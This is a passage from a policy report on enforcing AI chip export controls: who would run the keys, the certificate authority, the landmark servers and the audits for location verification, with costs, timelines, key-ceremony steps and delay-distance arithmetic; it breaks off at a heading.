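Supporters of location checks reply that the comparison is wrong because these checks involve no key to anyone's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that Clipper existed to make private messages readable, whereas location software cannot detect what a chip is computing. Clipper also used secret algorithms and new hardware, while companies would run location checks openly and could add them through a software update. The Action Fund adds that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

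The point about data is right for a key that a chip uses only to sign location replies, because a thief with that key could impersonate the chip but could not decrypt its owner's files. The point is weaker if the operator reuses the maker's existing keys, as Fleet Intelligence does. Customers rely on the same kind of attestation to confirm that a GPU is genuine before they send it confidential data. Whoever controlled the root key could certify a fake GPU and might trick a customer into sending data to it. A government that wants to make the Action Fund's argument should therefore have its own keys for location and leave the maker's root key alone.

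The argument about who holds the data is weaker now. Under the June text, Commerce could demand information for a registry from anyone in the supply chain, and Nvidia's new requirement is meant for BIS audits. The reply also doesn't cover operating licences. The holder of a licence-signing key still could not read any data, but could stop computers from working. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raised this danger, warning that attackers might disable chips through their security mechanisms.

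### Private firms with government accreditation

Some of the work is ordinary business for existing firms. Commercial certificate authorities certify websites, hosting companies run servers in many countries, and audit firms count stock in warehouses. These firms can recruit without waiting for a federal budget, and they don't sell the chips. Their contracts can start small, covering one region or one group of exporters.

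Auditing firms need official recognition, but BIS has no system for accrediting them, as Avellar acknowledged. Commerce would have to decide what an auditor must prove, who tests it and who pays if it makes a mistake. Until then, a firm could carry out checks for an exporter but would not know whether BIS would accept the results. The accreditation rules are therefore more likely than hiring to cause delay. BIS could save time by publishing provisional terms alongside its proposed rule and approving a few firms for high-risk exports first.

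Auditors have a common conflict of interest: the companies they inspect pay them. An exporter that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one. Commerce can reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself and collecting a standard fee. Accredited firms would answer to their accreditor as well as their clients, but losing accreditation is a real threat only if the accreditor sometimes repeats their inspections.

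Even an honest auditor can be deceived. In March 2026 US prosecutors alleged that an intermediary had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to Exame. They allege that about $510 million of that equipment went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and that those involved used replica servers to deceive inspectors. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Counting servers would miss this kind of fraud, but an auditor who had each chip sign a fresh reply during the visit could catch it. Private audit and key management therefore have to work together, whoever runs them.

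### A body run by several states

A foreign government may accept checks on its data centres more readily if a joint body runs them and gives it a say. Such a body would also suit an agreement between rivals, since neither would let the other hold the keys alone. It would answer to its member states, probably through a council. Those members would have a conflict of interest, because they would be inspecting themselves and one another.

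Such a body could split control of its keys so that it can sign only when at least *m* of *n* holders agree. Clipper was a two-of-two system. In Adi Shamir's 1979 method, the secret is a point on a curve and each holder receives a different point. When *m* is two, the curve is a straight line. Any two holders can work out the line from their points, but a single point leaves every possible secret equally likely. Larger values of *m* need more complicated curves. Newer methods let the holders sign together without ever assembling the whole key.

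The choice of *m* settles both how hard the key is to misuse and how easy it is to block. Misuse takes *m* holders, and blocking takes

*n* − *m* + 1.

In a three-of-five system, three states must collude to issue a false licence, and three must refuse to sign to block a valid one. In a five-of-five system, any member can veto a licence. The number of signatures required also affects reliability. If each holder is available on 95% of days and absences are unrelated, a two-of-two system can sign on about 90% of days, a five-of-five system on 77% and a three-of-five system on 99.9%. In a political dispute, however, absences would be related, because allies would probably refuse together.

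If members deadlocked over operating licences, law-abiding owners would be left without working chips. Members could avoid this by using split control only for the root key and rule changes, and letting a secretariat issue routine licences under a key that the members can withdraw. They would still have to agree beforehand what happens to existing licences if they fall out with each other.

Published proposals differ in what the states would share. The operating licences in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would give a treaty partner or a licensing authority a say in whether a chip runs. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save copies of the models they are training, which inspectors would compare with the developer's records. His scheme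 would not require anyone to be able to switch chips off, but it would show inspectors more of an owner's work than location checks do.

Any such body would have to build or borrow all five components, and the legal groundwork would come first. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argued that the international coordination needed even for the American bill did not exist. After years of negotiation, governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect four years and three months later, in April 1997. A few allies that supply chips or host large data centres could start faster with an informal agreement, but their inspectors would still need each host country's consent.

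### Dividing the work

For a first reporting scheme, the quickest sound arrangement is probably to divide the work. The chipmaker would collect signed replies, BIS would see the raw readings and decide how to respond, and accredited firms would visit the sites. This uses what Nvidia has already built without leaving Nvidia to judge its own customers.

Some of these choices are easier to reverse than others. A scheme can change its landmark operator with a software update, and its auditors when their contracts end. Control of a key is hard to change if the chip's permanent memory accepts only that key. Governments that may later want joint control should ask chipmakers to build in a secure way to replace the licensing key, and they need to do so before production starts.

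The assignments below are assumptions about who could plausibly do each job. Under every option, the maker still has to put the device keys into the chips.

| Component | Chip maker | Government agency | Accredited firms | Body run by several states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and certificates | Maker, under its existing root key | NIST or a national laboratory | Commercial certificate authority | Member states, with split control of the root key |
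| Landmark servers | Maker's own servers, with BIS access to raw readings | BIS, through a contractor | Hosting or network-measurement firm with no stake in chip sales | Regional operators that share readings with all members |
| Licensing | Maker signs on BIS's instruction | BIS | Firm checks applications and BIS approves them | Secretariat, under rules that members agree |
| Revocation | BIS decides and the maker carries it out | BIS decides, with appeals to a separate body | BIS decides and the certificate authority carries it out | Members vote and the secretariat carries it out |
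| Audit staff | Maker's compliance team, with BIS spot checks | BIS analysts and export control officers | Auditors whom BIS assigns | Joint inspectorate, with host countries' consent |

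## Setting up key management and a certificate authority

Nvidia already installs and certifies device keys in its recent data-centre GPUs, which leaves a regulator less to build for a reporting rule. The regulator must first decide whether to rely on Nvidia's keys or create its own root key. If it needs its own, a year is a reasonable allowance. This is an assumption, but the histories of two real authorities give it some support. Creating the root key takes a day, and most of the year goes on documents, vetting and tests.

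### What Nvidia and AMD already run

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how an Nvidia GPU proves its identity. Nvidia fuses a device key into the silicon at the factory. When the GPU starts up, it uses its fused secret and measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which signs its reports. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

A chain of five certificates links a GPU's attestation report to Nvidia's root key. The GPU supplies the two lowest, and Nvidia's driver software supplies the other three. Because someone might have tampered with the driver, the program that checks the report uses its own stored copy of the root certificate instead of the driver's. It checks with an Nvidia server whether each certificate is still valid, then compares the GPU's measurements with Nvidia's reference values.

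A chip authority should divide up its signing keys as Nvidia does, rather than sign every device with its root key. In its documentation for network switches, Nvidia (2026) describes a root key, a second-level key held at its headquarters and a separate signing authority for each factory. A thief who broke into one factory's signing system could certify fakes in that factory's name, but Nvidia could withdraw that authority's certificate without affecting devices from other factories.

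Not every covered chip has a usable key. Hopper was the first GPU family to support a trusted execution environment, a protected mode for confidential work, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). The older A100 lacks this mode. Fleet Intelligence does not attest Hopper chips, but this seems to be a limit of the tool rather than the hardware, because Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure for Hopper and Blackwell chips in the protected mode. According to Nvidia's set-up guide for the tool, *RPM Installation*, Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and newer chips running outside that mode, so a rule that relied on it alone would also miss Blackwell chips whose owners use the protected mode.

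AMD's position is less clear. In its brochure for the MI350 AI chips, AMD advertises device identity and attestation as a way to verify that a GPU is genuine. The company also runs an online service that supplies a certificate for each chip, but the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, lists it as a service for AMD's server processors, not its AI accelerators. Commerce would need to ask AMD whether outsiders can check an MI350 in the same way.

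| Chips | Can they prove their identity? | What a regulator could use at first |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and older | Not by Nvidia's GPU attestation | Audits and serial numbers |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes, in the protected mode | Nvidia's attestation service, but not Fleet Intelligence |
| Nvidia Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre chips | Yes | Fleet Intelligence, or the attestation service for Blackwell chips in the protected mode |
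| Nvidia consumer Blackwell cards | Not by Nvidia's GPU attestation | Audits and serial numbers |
| AMD MI350 series | AMD advertises it | AMD's attestation, if AMD opens it to outside checks |

The entry for consumer cards is based on *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which also notes that Nvidia's attestation does not show where a machine is.

Sales records may help with chips that have no usable key. AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* describes a service in which a customer enters a chip's serial number and receives a signed record of its origin, including its factory and its place on the silicon wafer. An inspector could use this to check a number read off a chip. But a number can be copied onto a fake, so the record is weaker evidence than a fresh signature from the chip.

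### When the maker's certificates are enough

Nvidia's certificates are probably sufficient for a first reporting scheme. Petrie, who gave the one-year estimate for firmware licences, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in the processors. IAPS research cited in the same article estimated that rolling out a firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Although the estimate comes from outsiders, it suggests that using the existing keys would cost less than building a certificate authority.

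The drawback is dependence on Nvidia. Even Intel, which sells a service that checks whether computers are trustworthy, forwards evidence about Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia's service and passes back the answer. Nvidia can also change the terms of access. It announced that from 15 August 2025 users of its attestation services would need an access key from an Nvidia account. An enforcement agency can't rely on an account that its supplier could close, though requiring one is a normal precaution for a company.

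Nvidia's privacy terms are another obstacle. Nvidia collects the internet address and unique identity of each GPU it checks to provide the service and for security and troubleshooting. It promises to delete the data once it no longer needs them for those purposes, which don't include export enforcement. BIS would need a legal right to the records, a minimum period for keeping them and guaranteed access to the reference values and certificate status. It could get all of this through its rule or a contract, without owning a key.

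There are three situations in which a regulator does need its own root:

- It issues operating licences. A chip has to recognise the licensing body's signature, and if that signature depended on Nvidia's root, Nvidia could issue licences itself.
- Several makers' chips are in the scheme and the regulator wants one set of rules for all of them, including the power to reject a maker's factory.
- Other governments share control and will not accept an American company's key at the top.

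A regulator with its own root would not have to replace the device keys. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), a specification from an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, allows a device's owner to add an alternative certificate for the same key. The regulator could use this method to certify a key that Nvidia has already certified. The chip would then have one certificate chain leading to Nvidia's root and another leading to the regulator's, and whoever checked the chip could choose which to trust.

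Hardware support for customers' certificates varies. Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network card has spare slots for them, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. But the separate security controllers in some Nvidia systems, which Nvidia (2026) calls external roots of trust, accept only Nvidia's own attestation certificates. The regulator could still use its own certificate with these systems, because the specification allows it to be stored off the device, for example in the registry. The chip would sign with its existing key, and the regulator would look up its own certificate for that key.

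This also works for chips already in use. At enrolment, the regulator would check Nvidia's certificate chain once to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine GPU, then sign its own certificate for that key. After that, it would rely less on Nvidia. But a fake chip that passed this check would receive a genuine government certificate, so high-risk exports should be enrolled with an inspector present or before they leave the factory.

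The authority would have to certify landmark servers as well as AI chips, because the design in *Location Verification for AI Chips* has the chip and the landmark server authenticate each other before any timing starts. There may be only a few hundred landmarks, but they need their certificates before the first location check.

### The steps before the first certificate

**Policy and practice statement.** A certificate policy states what a certificate guarantees, who may request one, how the authority protects its keys and who pays if it makes a mistake. A certification practice statement describes how staff carry out those rules. Some authorities combine the two. DigiCert (2025), a commercial certificate authority, had reached version 3.17 of its combined document for private systems by September 2025, so a new authority should expect to keep revising its own. It can start from a published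 example and a standard outline. The hard decisions are specific to chips, such as whether a certificate should only identify the device or also name its registered owner. Naming the owner would require a new certificate at every resale, so it is simpler to certify the device and record ownership in the registry.

**Secure site.** The root key needs a locked room inside a guarded building, with cameras, alarms and a safe that no one can open alone. Renting space in a high-security data centre avoids construction. The factories need protection too, and the Open Compute Project advises designers to assume that the manufacturing network is fully compromised.

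One figure for the cost of factory security comes from Infineon, a German chip maker, which in 2020 studied using isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor for final programming and testing. The rooms would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, an Infineon director said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Infineon instead put a secret key into each chip at the factory. An extra $3 would be trivial for an AI chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but the increase per AI chip could be larger. Much of the expense came from minimum quantities and from paying for the room at full capacity, and a maker of AI chips would spread those costs over far fewer units.

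**Hardware security modules.** Cryptographic modules bought by US agencies must be validated against a federal standard, now FIPS 140-3. A laboratory tests the module, and then NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results. Manufacturers have commonly waited more than a year for that review. The authority can avoid this wait by buying a model that already has a certificate, which takes weeks or months to deliver. It has to wait for a review only if it needs a new module or changes to a validated one, and two years is a cautious assumption for that.

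Under NIST's transition plan, certificates for modules validated to the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026. Agencies may keep these modules in existing systems but should not choose them for new ones. A buyer should therefore check the exact model and firmware version against NIST's public list before signing the contract. An unusual signature algorithm could rule out most of the validated models, so the chip designers and the authority need to agree early on which algorithm to use.

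**Staff.** No single person should be able to create a false certificate. One group approves requests from factories, another runs the machines, and a third holds the shares that unlock the root key. An internal auditor from outside these groups reads the logs. Members of the third group meet only a few times a year, so they can have other jobs. The rest are full-time staff who need background checks, and any who need a government security clearance could take much longer to start.

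### A three-of-five key ceremony

A key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which staff create a key in front of witnesses, so that outsiders have reason to believe nobody made a secret copy. If BIS, NIST, an allied government, an audit firm and a university each appointed one person to hold a share of the root key, and any three of the five shares could unlock it, the Commerce Department would control two shares through BIS and NIST and would still need a third from outside the department.

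1. Witnesses compare the module's serial number and seals with the delivery record.
2. An operator instructs the module to generate the root key. The private half never leaves the module in readable form.
3. The module splits its unlocking secret into five shares and writes each to a smart card. The shareholders set their own PINs.
4. The operator locks the module. Shareholders 1, 2 and 3 unlock it and it signs the root certificate.
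5. The operator locks it again. Shareholders 3, 4 and 5 unlock it and it signs certificates for the factory authorities. All five cards have now worked at least once.
6. Shareholders 1 and 2 try to unlock it by themselves and fail.
7. The operator makes an encrypted copy for a module at the backup site, and the witnesses write down a fingerprint of the public key, a short code that identifies it.
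8. The shareholders seal their cards in tamper-evident bags and take them to separate places. The root module goes into the safe, disconnected from any network.

No site should hold more than two of the five cards, because a fire that destroyed three would leave too few for a quorum. The cards therefore need at least three locations. No organisation should hold more than two cards either.

### Tests, audit and backup

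Before it certifies chips for sale, the authority should issue certificates to engineering samples and send the system requests that it should refuse, such as requests to certify a serial number that already has a certificate, a chip that failed testing and was scrapped, or a batch larger than the factory's output. The number of certificates should exactly match the number of good chips. The Open Compute Project's specification calls for audits of the number of certificates that an authority signs, which is one of the cheapest ways to detect that someone has been making extra certificates.

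Signing capacity is unlikely to be a problem. If a scheme certified a million chips a year, an assumed round number, the authority would sign about 2,740 certificates a day, or about two a minute. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that certifies websites, signs several million a day.

An independent auditor then checks whether staff follow the practice statement. The auditor can assess readiness on a single date before launch, but can't audit operations until there are some months of records. The scheme would therefore have only a readiness report for its first few months.

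Staff should move the encrypted copy of the root key to a vault on the day of the ceremony. Equipping the backup site to issue certificates takes longer and can be done during the tests. Before any factory starts production, staff should prove that the backup site works by restoring the key there with a quorum present.

| Step | Time | One-off cost | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and practice statement | 2–4 months | $0.1–0.3 million | – |
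| Rented secure site | 3–6 months | $0.3–1.0 million | Modules, staff |
| Six validated modules | 2–4 months | $0.2–0.4 million | Site, staff |
| Recruitment and vetting | 3–9 months | In running costs | Site, modules |
| Key ceremony and rehearsals | 1 month | $0.05–0.1 million | – |
| Test issuance | 2–3 months | $0.1–0.3 million | Backup site |
| Readiness audit | 1–2 months | $0.1–0.2 million | Backup site |
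| Backup site | 2–4 months | $0.2–0.7 million | Tests, audit |

All these figures are assumptions. Site, modules and staff proceed together, and vetting may take the longest of the three. The critical path is therefore policy, vetting, ceremony, tests and audit:

2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 9 months in the fast case,

4 + 9 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 19 months in the slow case.

The one-off costs total about $1 million to $3 million. Ten full-time staff, at CBO's average cost per person, would add as much each year as CBO's whole allowance for extra work at BIS.

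### How long two real authorities took

A group that included staff from Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation incorporated the organisation behind Let's Encrypt in May 2013. The organisation announced the project in November 2014, created its root key in June 2015 and issued its first certificate that September. It opened the service to the public in December and dropped the "beta" label in April 2016, 35 months after incorporation and 17 months after the announcement. The budget for 2017 was about $2.9 million, roughly 70% of it for staff, and about ten people worked on the project full-time.

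Let's Encrypt spent the early months finding sponsors and partners, much as a chip authority would spend time waiting for a mandate and an appropriation. The 17 months after the announcement are a better guide to how long the building work would take, and they are near the slow end of the range above. Let's Encrypt had to write software that any website could use automatically, while a chip authority would have only a few factories as customers. Let's Encrypt also postponed its public opening from September to December 2015 to make the system more secure and stable.

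Let's Encrypt also had to deal with existing browsers and phones that did not recognise its new root. It arranged for IdenTrust, an established authority, to vouch for its certificates. Otherwise it would have had to wait until August 2018, when the last major software maker accepted its root. A chip regulator could likewise ask Nvidia to vouch for its certificates, and use Nvidia's chain until its own was ready.

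The other case is the root of the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. A single root key lets computers detect forged addresses. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, holds the key under government-approved arrangements with Verisign, the company that maintains the root file. The US government announced the plan to sign the root in June 2009 and hoped to finish that year. ICANN held the first key ceremony in June 2010, and the signed root went live on 15 July, 13 months after the announcement. The organisations already existed and had run the root for years. They needed much of the time to introduce the change on the root servers in stages, in case the larger signed replies broke older equipment.

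ICANN's ceremonies resemble the example above. It has two sites, in Virginia and California, each with seven outside volunteers, at least three of whom must attend to unlock the key. ICANN signs only a short list of other keys a few times a year, whereas a chip authority has to certify every chip.

Replacing the root key took much longer than creating it. ICANN had planned to replace the key after about five years of use. It generated the new key in October 2016 and scheduled the change for 11 October 2017, but postponed it two weeks beforehand because new data showed that a significant number of network operators' computers still trusted only the old key. Those computers would have stopped resolving addresses for their users. ICANN spent the extra year contacting operators and made the change on 11 October 2018, with little disruption.

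How much of this difficulty a chip authority would face depends on where the root's public key is stored. For location checks, most copies are on the regulator's own servers, so staff can install a new root and sign new certificates for the existing device keys within weeks. For operating licences, the chips check the authority's signature, so the public key is stored in every chip. Some chips will be offline when the root is replaced, and some owners will have good reason to refuse the update.

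The maker should therefore build in at least two public keys before production, with the matching private keys in different vaults. The authority uses the first and keeps the rest for a planned replacement or an emergency. It should measure how many chips accept the new key before it retires the old one, as ICANN eventually did. ICANN allowed two and a half years for its next replacement, from generating the key in April 2024 to a planned change in October 2026. For chips that check licences, two years is a sensible minimum for replacing a key.

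### Leaked keys, lost cards and older chips

In 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia and published two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Other criminals used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software, and Windows accepted some of it even though the certificates had expired. The stolen keys were for signing software, not for identifying GPUs, but the case shows that a leading chip maker can lose a signing key, and that an expiry date offers little protection if devices don't enforce it.

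The first signs of a leak at a chip authority would be more certificates than chips, a certificate for a serial number that no factory used, or signatures made when nobody had opened the safe. Staff can find these only if the logs are complete. In 2011 an intruder issued hundreds of false certificates at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and nobody could establish a full list. Browser makers stopped trusting the company altogether, and it was bankrupt within weeks. A chip authority that couldn't list its false certificates would have to abandon every certificate under the affected key. Using separate keys for each factory, and perhaps for each quarter's production, would limit how many chips it had to enrol again.

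A lost quorum gives less warning, because nothing goes wrong until staff need the key. Suppose each card has an independent 5% chance a year of becoming unusable through loss, damage, a forgotten PIN or its holder's death. The chance that at least three of the five are unusable is about 0.1% after one year and 8% after five years without replacements. The remedy is to test every card annually and hold a new ceremony as soon as one fails, while enough cards still work.

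Even with enough key holders for a quorum, a signing ceremony may not be able to go ahead on time. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed an ICANN ceremony by several days. Two months later, during the pandemic, ICANN prepared nine months' worth of signatures in one session instead of the usual three months' worth. A chip authority can also prepare signatures in advance and keep factory certificates valid long enough that a missed ceremony doesn't stop production.

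Some chips will have been made before the authority existed. The regulator can enrol those with a maker's key, as described above, but only if their owners connect them or present them to an inspector, which smugglers won't do. If few of the older chips exported to a region are enrolled by the deadline, the chips may have been diverted, or their owners may just not have received the letter. Chips with no usable key can only be audited, and these audits will be needed until the chips are too old to matter.

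Tee and Happel warned that people with physical access to a device may be able to extract its key, so the authority has to plan for individual keys being stolen. The risk continues after a chip is discarded. A Keysight executive told Semiconductor Engineering that secrets recovered from discarded hardware could in theory give a GPU "an entirely different life".

Tamper-resistant packaging makes a chip's key harder to extract, but not impossible. The authority can limit what a thief gains by giving every chip its own key, so that one extraction yields only one false identity. A key shared by a whole model would let a thief impersonate every chip of that model. The landmark operator should look for one identity replying from two places, and inspectors should occasionally compare a chip's signed reply with the physical chip in the rack. Where a single site holds thousands of chips and the owner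 has the money and motive to cheat, valid signatures should reduce the number of visits but never replace them entirely.

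## Setting up landmark servers

A landmark server has to be near enough to a chip to get a quick reply, and how near depends on how far the chip is from a country where it isn't allowed. In Singapore, one well-placed server might be enough to confirm that every law-abiding owner's chips are outside prohibited countries. In northern Vietnam, an operator might need several servers, and some law-abiding owners' chips would still fail the check. A first regional network would probably take six to fifteen months to set up and cost between $1.6 million and $5.8 million a year to run, mostly for staff. These totals are based on assumptions, because nobody has published a measured cost for such a network.

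### What a reply time can rule out

Because the signal crosses the fibre twice, at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, each millisecond of the round trip allows for 100 kilometres of distance:

*D* = 100 × *R*,

where *D* is the greatest possible distance in kilometres and *R* is the round trip in milliseconds. A chip that replies in 1 millisecond is within 100 kilometres of the landmark. The reply may return by a different route, but this can't break the limit, because each leg has to cover at least the straight-line distance.

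If a chip is declared at a data centre in Singapore, 20 kilometres from a landmark, and its fastest reply takes 1 millisecond, it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia but it can't be in China. Leaving aside disputed islands, the nearest part of China is Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds. The chip would still pass even if its owner's connection were many times slower than it should be.

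Now take a chip declared at a site in northern Vietnam, 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. The landmark is 30 kilometres further south, so it is 180 kilometres from the border. A reply within 1.8 milliseconds clears the chip. An honest reply needs at least 0.3 milliseconds to cover the 30 kilometres each way, which leaves 1.5 milliseconds for detours, congestion and processing. If the operator put the landmark 30 kilometres north of the site instead, it would be only 120 kilometres from the border. The cut-off would fall to 1.2 milliseconds and the margin to 0.9. In general,

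margin = (*b* − *d*) / 100,

where *b* is the distance from the landmark to the border and *d* the distance from the landmark to the chip, both in kilometres. Since *b* can't exceed *d* by more than the chip's own distance from the border, no landmark can give this site a margin above 1.5 milliseconds. Adding landmarks improves the chance that one of them gets a reply inside the margin, but doesn't widen it.

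*Location Verification for AI Chips*, the implementation outline, recommends more landmarks near the borders of restricted countries. The arithmetic implies that these landmarks should be beside the chips or farther from the border than the chips are.

| Declared location | Nearest place of concern | Approximate distance | Cut-off, signal in fibre | Cut-off, signal at the speed of light in a vacuum |
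|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | Hainan, China | 1,800 km | 18 ms | 12 ms |
| Northern Vietnam (example) | Chinese border | 150 km | 1.5 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Dubai | Iranian coast | 150 km | 1.5 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Gdańsk | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1.0 ms | 0.7 ms |

The cut-offs assume a landmark server right beside the chip. The Gulf is an easy case if Commerce is concerned only about China, but it is as hard as northern Vietnam if Commerce is also concerned about Iran.

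The last column is for an adversary who can send signals faster than fibre allows. Radio travels at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres a millisecond. Suppose a smuggler in the Vietnamese example puts the chip 50 kilometres inside China, 230 kilometres from the landmark, and connects it by a chain of radio towers. The reply could arrive in about 1.53 milliseconds. The fibre formula would put the chip at most 153 kilometres away, and the operator would wrongly clear it. Using the vacuum speed in the formula prevents this, but chips that are where they should be then fail more often. The IAPS report *Location Verification for AI Chips* tried this stricter limit on real ping times and judged that nearby machines might fail to clear in more than half of cases. The fibre limit is good enough for most countries, since it would take a government to build a string of towers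 across a guarded border.

Processing time uses up the margin as well. The timed reply has to include a signature from the AI chip itself. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave the server's ordinary processor in Singapore to reply and put the AI chip in China. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the chip seems up to 500 kilometres further away than it is. That is harmless in Singapore, but it would mean that no chip in northern Vietnam could ever pass. The operator can subtract the signing time, but only the shortest time any chip of that model could achieve. If it subtracts 5 milliseconds and a smuggler's chip can sign in 3, the chip can be up to 200 kilometres further away than it appears. The H100 demonstration showed that the exchange works, but before relying on it near a border, a regulator would also want signing times for each model of chip, measured under load.

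### Choosing sites and renting servers

The operator should begin with the countries that legally import the most chips, then look at how their networks connect. In places with less developed networks, a provider may send traffic between two local addresses through a distant exchange. Suppose the Vietnamese data centre and the landmark used different providers, which exchanged traffic only in Ho Chi Minh City, about 1,100 kilometres to the south. Messages between them would travel about 2,200 kilometres each way, and the reply would take at least 22 milliseconds. As far as the operator could tell, the chip might be almost anywhere in southern China. The IAPS report describes a real detour, in which a message from Moscow to New York passed through Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500.

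Renting servers from cloud companies is quick, and the outline recommends it to avoid building hardware. It also recommends choosing data centres with direct links to the chip owners' internet providers, because private backbone networks can add delay. These recommendations conflict, since large cloud companies often carry traffic on private backbones. Where the margin is 15 milliseconds, the operator can ignore the conflict and rent the cheapest servers. Near a border, it should rent space in a building where local providers connect to each other, and perhaps install its own machine there.

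A second advantage of ownership is that the operator knows where the machine is. A cloud company may tell its customers only which city or region a server is in, and an error of 50 kilometres would use up a third of the distance in the Vietnamese example. A dishonest host could also move the landmark closer to a smuggler's site so that replies from diverted chips arrive quickly. The contract should therefore name the building, and someone should visit it to check that the machine's serial number matches its certificate.

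Landmarks can also check each other between visits. Hanoi and Singapore are about 2,200 kilometres apart, so a server supposedly in Hanoi that answers a Singapore landmark in 15 milliseconds over fibre must be somewhere else. This test only catches a server that has moved closer to another landmark, because one that has moved away just looks slow, so the operator needs landmarks in several directions. The method preferred in the outline, from Peiyao Sheng and colleagues (2024), is designed to stay accurate when a fraction of the landmarks are faulty or hostile.

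### Clocks that the operator can trust

The landmark should do all the timing. The IAPS report describes a version of delay-based verification in which the chip instead stamps a message with the current time. The chip and the landmark would then need synchronised clocks, and a disagreement of 1 millisecond would shift the estimated distance by 200 kilometres. The owner, who controls the chip's surroundings, would also have a reason to tamper with its clock.

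The landmark uses its own clock to time the round trip, from sending the challenge to receiving the reply. Ordinary hardware is accurate enough for this. A clock that runs fast or slow by 50 parts per million mismeasures a 1-millisecond interval by 50 nanoseconds, a distance error of five metres.

Trusting the machine that keeps the time is harder. On a rented virtual server, whoever runs the underlying system could change the clock and make a reply seem quicker than it was. The outline proposes running the landmark's software in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that can attest to the software it is running. The operator still has to confirm that the enclave gets its time from a source the host can't alter, since protecting the program doesn't automatically protect the clock.

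### Calibration and what it can't prove

The physical limit is calculated as if a straight fibre connected each chip to the landmark. Real routes are longer, so the limit overstates most distances, and calibration corrects for this. In the method of Sheng and colleagues, as the outline describes it, landmarks at known places ping each other and record each delay with the true distance. The operator then plots distance against delay and draws a curve above about 95% of the points. A chip is probably no farther away than the distance the curve gives for its delay.

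Suppose the Vietnamese chip's fastest reply takes 2.4 milliseconds. The chip could then physically be up to 240 kilometres from the landmark server, which is too far to confirm that it is in Vietnam. But the region's curve of delay against distance might show that 95% of machines with that delay are within 110 kilometres, in which case the chip is probably in Vietnam.

The curve shows only where a chip probably is, because about one point in twenty lies above it. A smuggler can also deliberately make a chip reply faster than the curve predicts for its distance. The IAPS report warns about dark fibre, which is unused cable that a customer can rent for its own traffic. Without congestion and detours, a signal travels at close to the full speed of light in fibre. A chip inside China, 220 kilometres from the landmark, could reply over a direct line in little more than 2.2 milliseconds, and the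 calibrated curve would wrongly place it in Vietnam.

The operator should therefore keep the two results separate. A system that reported only the calibrated estimate would look more accurate but be easier to fool. A chip that passes the physical test needs no further attention. One that passes only the calibrated test goes on a lower-priority list for an occasional visit, and analysts look first at chips that fail both.

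For border sites, the outline also suggests satellite positioning with authenticated signals, which the European Galileo system provides. The owner would have to install an antenna. The IAPS report cautions that an attacker might record and replay encrypted satellite signals, a related method. An antenna could still provide additional evidence for a law-abiding owner whose network is too slow to pass.

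The curve goes out of date as the network changes, for example when a new cable shortens routes or a broken one forces traffic onto longer ones. The landmarks can ping each other every day and update the curve automatically, but someone should check any sudden jump before the new curve takes effect. If delays to a chip and to a nearby landmark rise together, the network has probably changed, but if only the chip's delay rises, the chip may have moved. The operator should also keep every old curve with its dates, because an owner who disputes a past reading will need to see the calibration used at the time.

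### Customers' firewalls and repeated readings

In the outline's design, the chip's server opens an encrypted connection to one landmark. That landmark passes the chip's address to others near the declared location, and each of them connects to the server and takes its own measurements. The customer's firewall therefore has to accept incoming traffic from several unfamiliar machines, which many security teams will resist. It would be easier to have the chip's server open every connection itself, because the firewall would then only have to allow outgoing traffic to a short published list of addresses.

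The list of landmark addresses should include spares from the start. Otherwise, whenever the operator replaces a landmark, hundreds of customers will have to change their firewalls, and those who forget will lose contact with the new one. Having several addresses also keeps the service running if one landmark fails or someone floods it with traffic.

Changing a firewall rule takes minutes, but getting it approved in a bank or a government cloud can take months. If a scheme covered, say, 500 data centres and each needed one day of help, the support staff would have 500 days of work, which is more than two people could do in a year.

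Once the connection works, each landmark takes a burst of readings, typically 20, and keeps the fastest. Congestion can only slow a reply, so the fastest reading best reflects the physical distance. If one reply took 1.3 milliseconds, the chip was within 130 kilometres, even if the other 19 took 4 milliseconds. A chip that fails during the day may pass if the burst is repeated at night or at a weekend, when there is less traffic.

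Landmark servers would handle little traffic. If a million chips each answered 20 challenges from each of three landmarks once a week, they would send 60 million replies, or about 100 a second across the whole network. Export enforcement doesn't need real-time tracking, and weekly readings need little computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that real-time tracking would require "vast infrastructure" and international cooperation. The argument about cooperation is stronger than the one about infrastructure, since landmarks depend on local hosts and on customers who open their firewalls.

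### How many landmarks are enough

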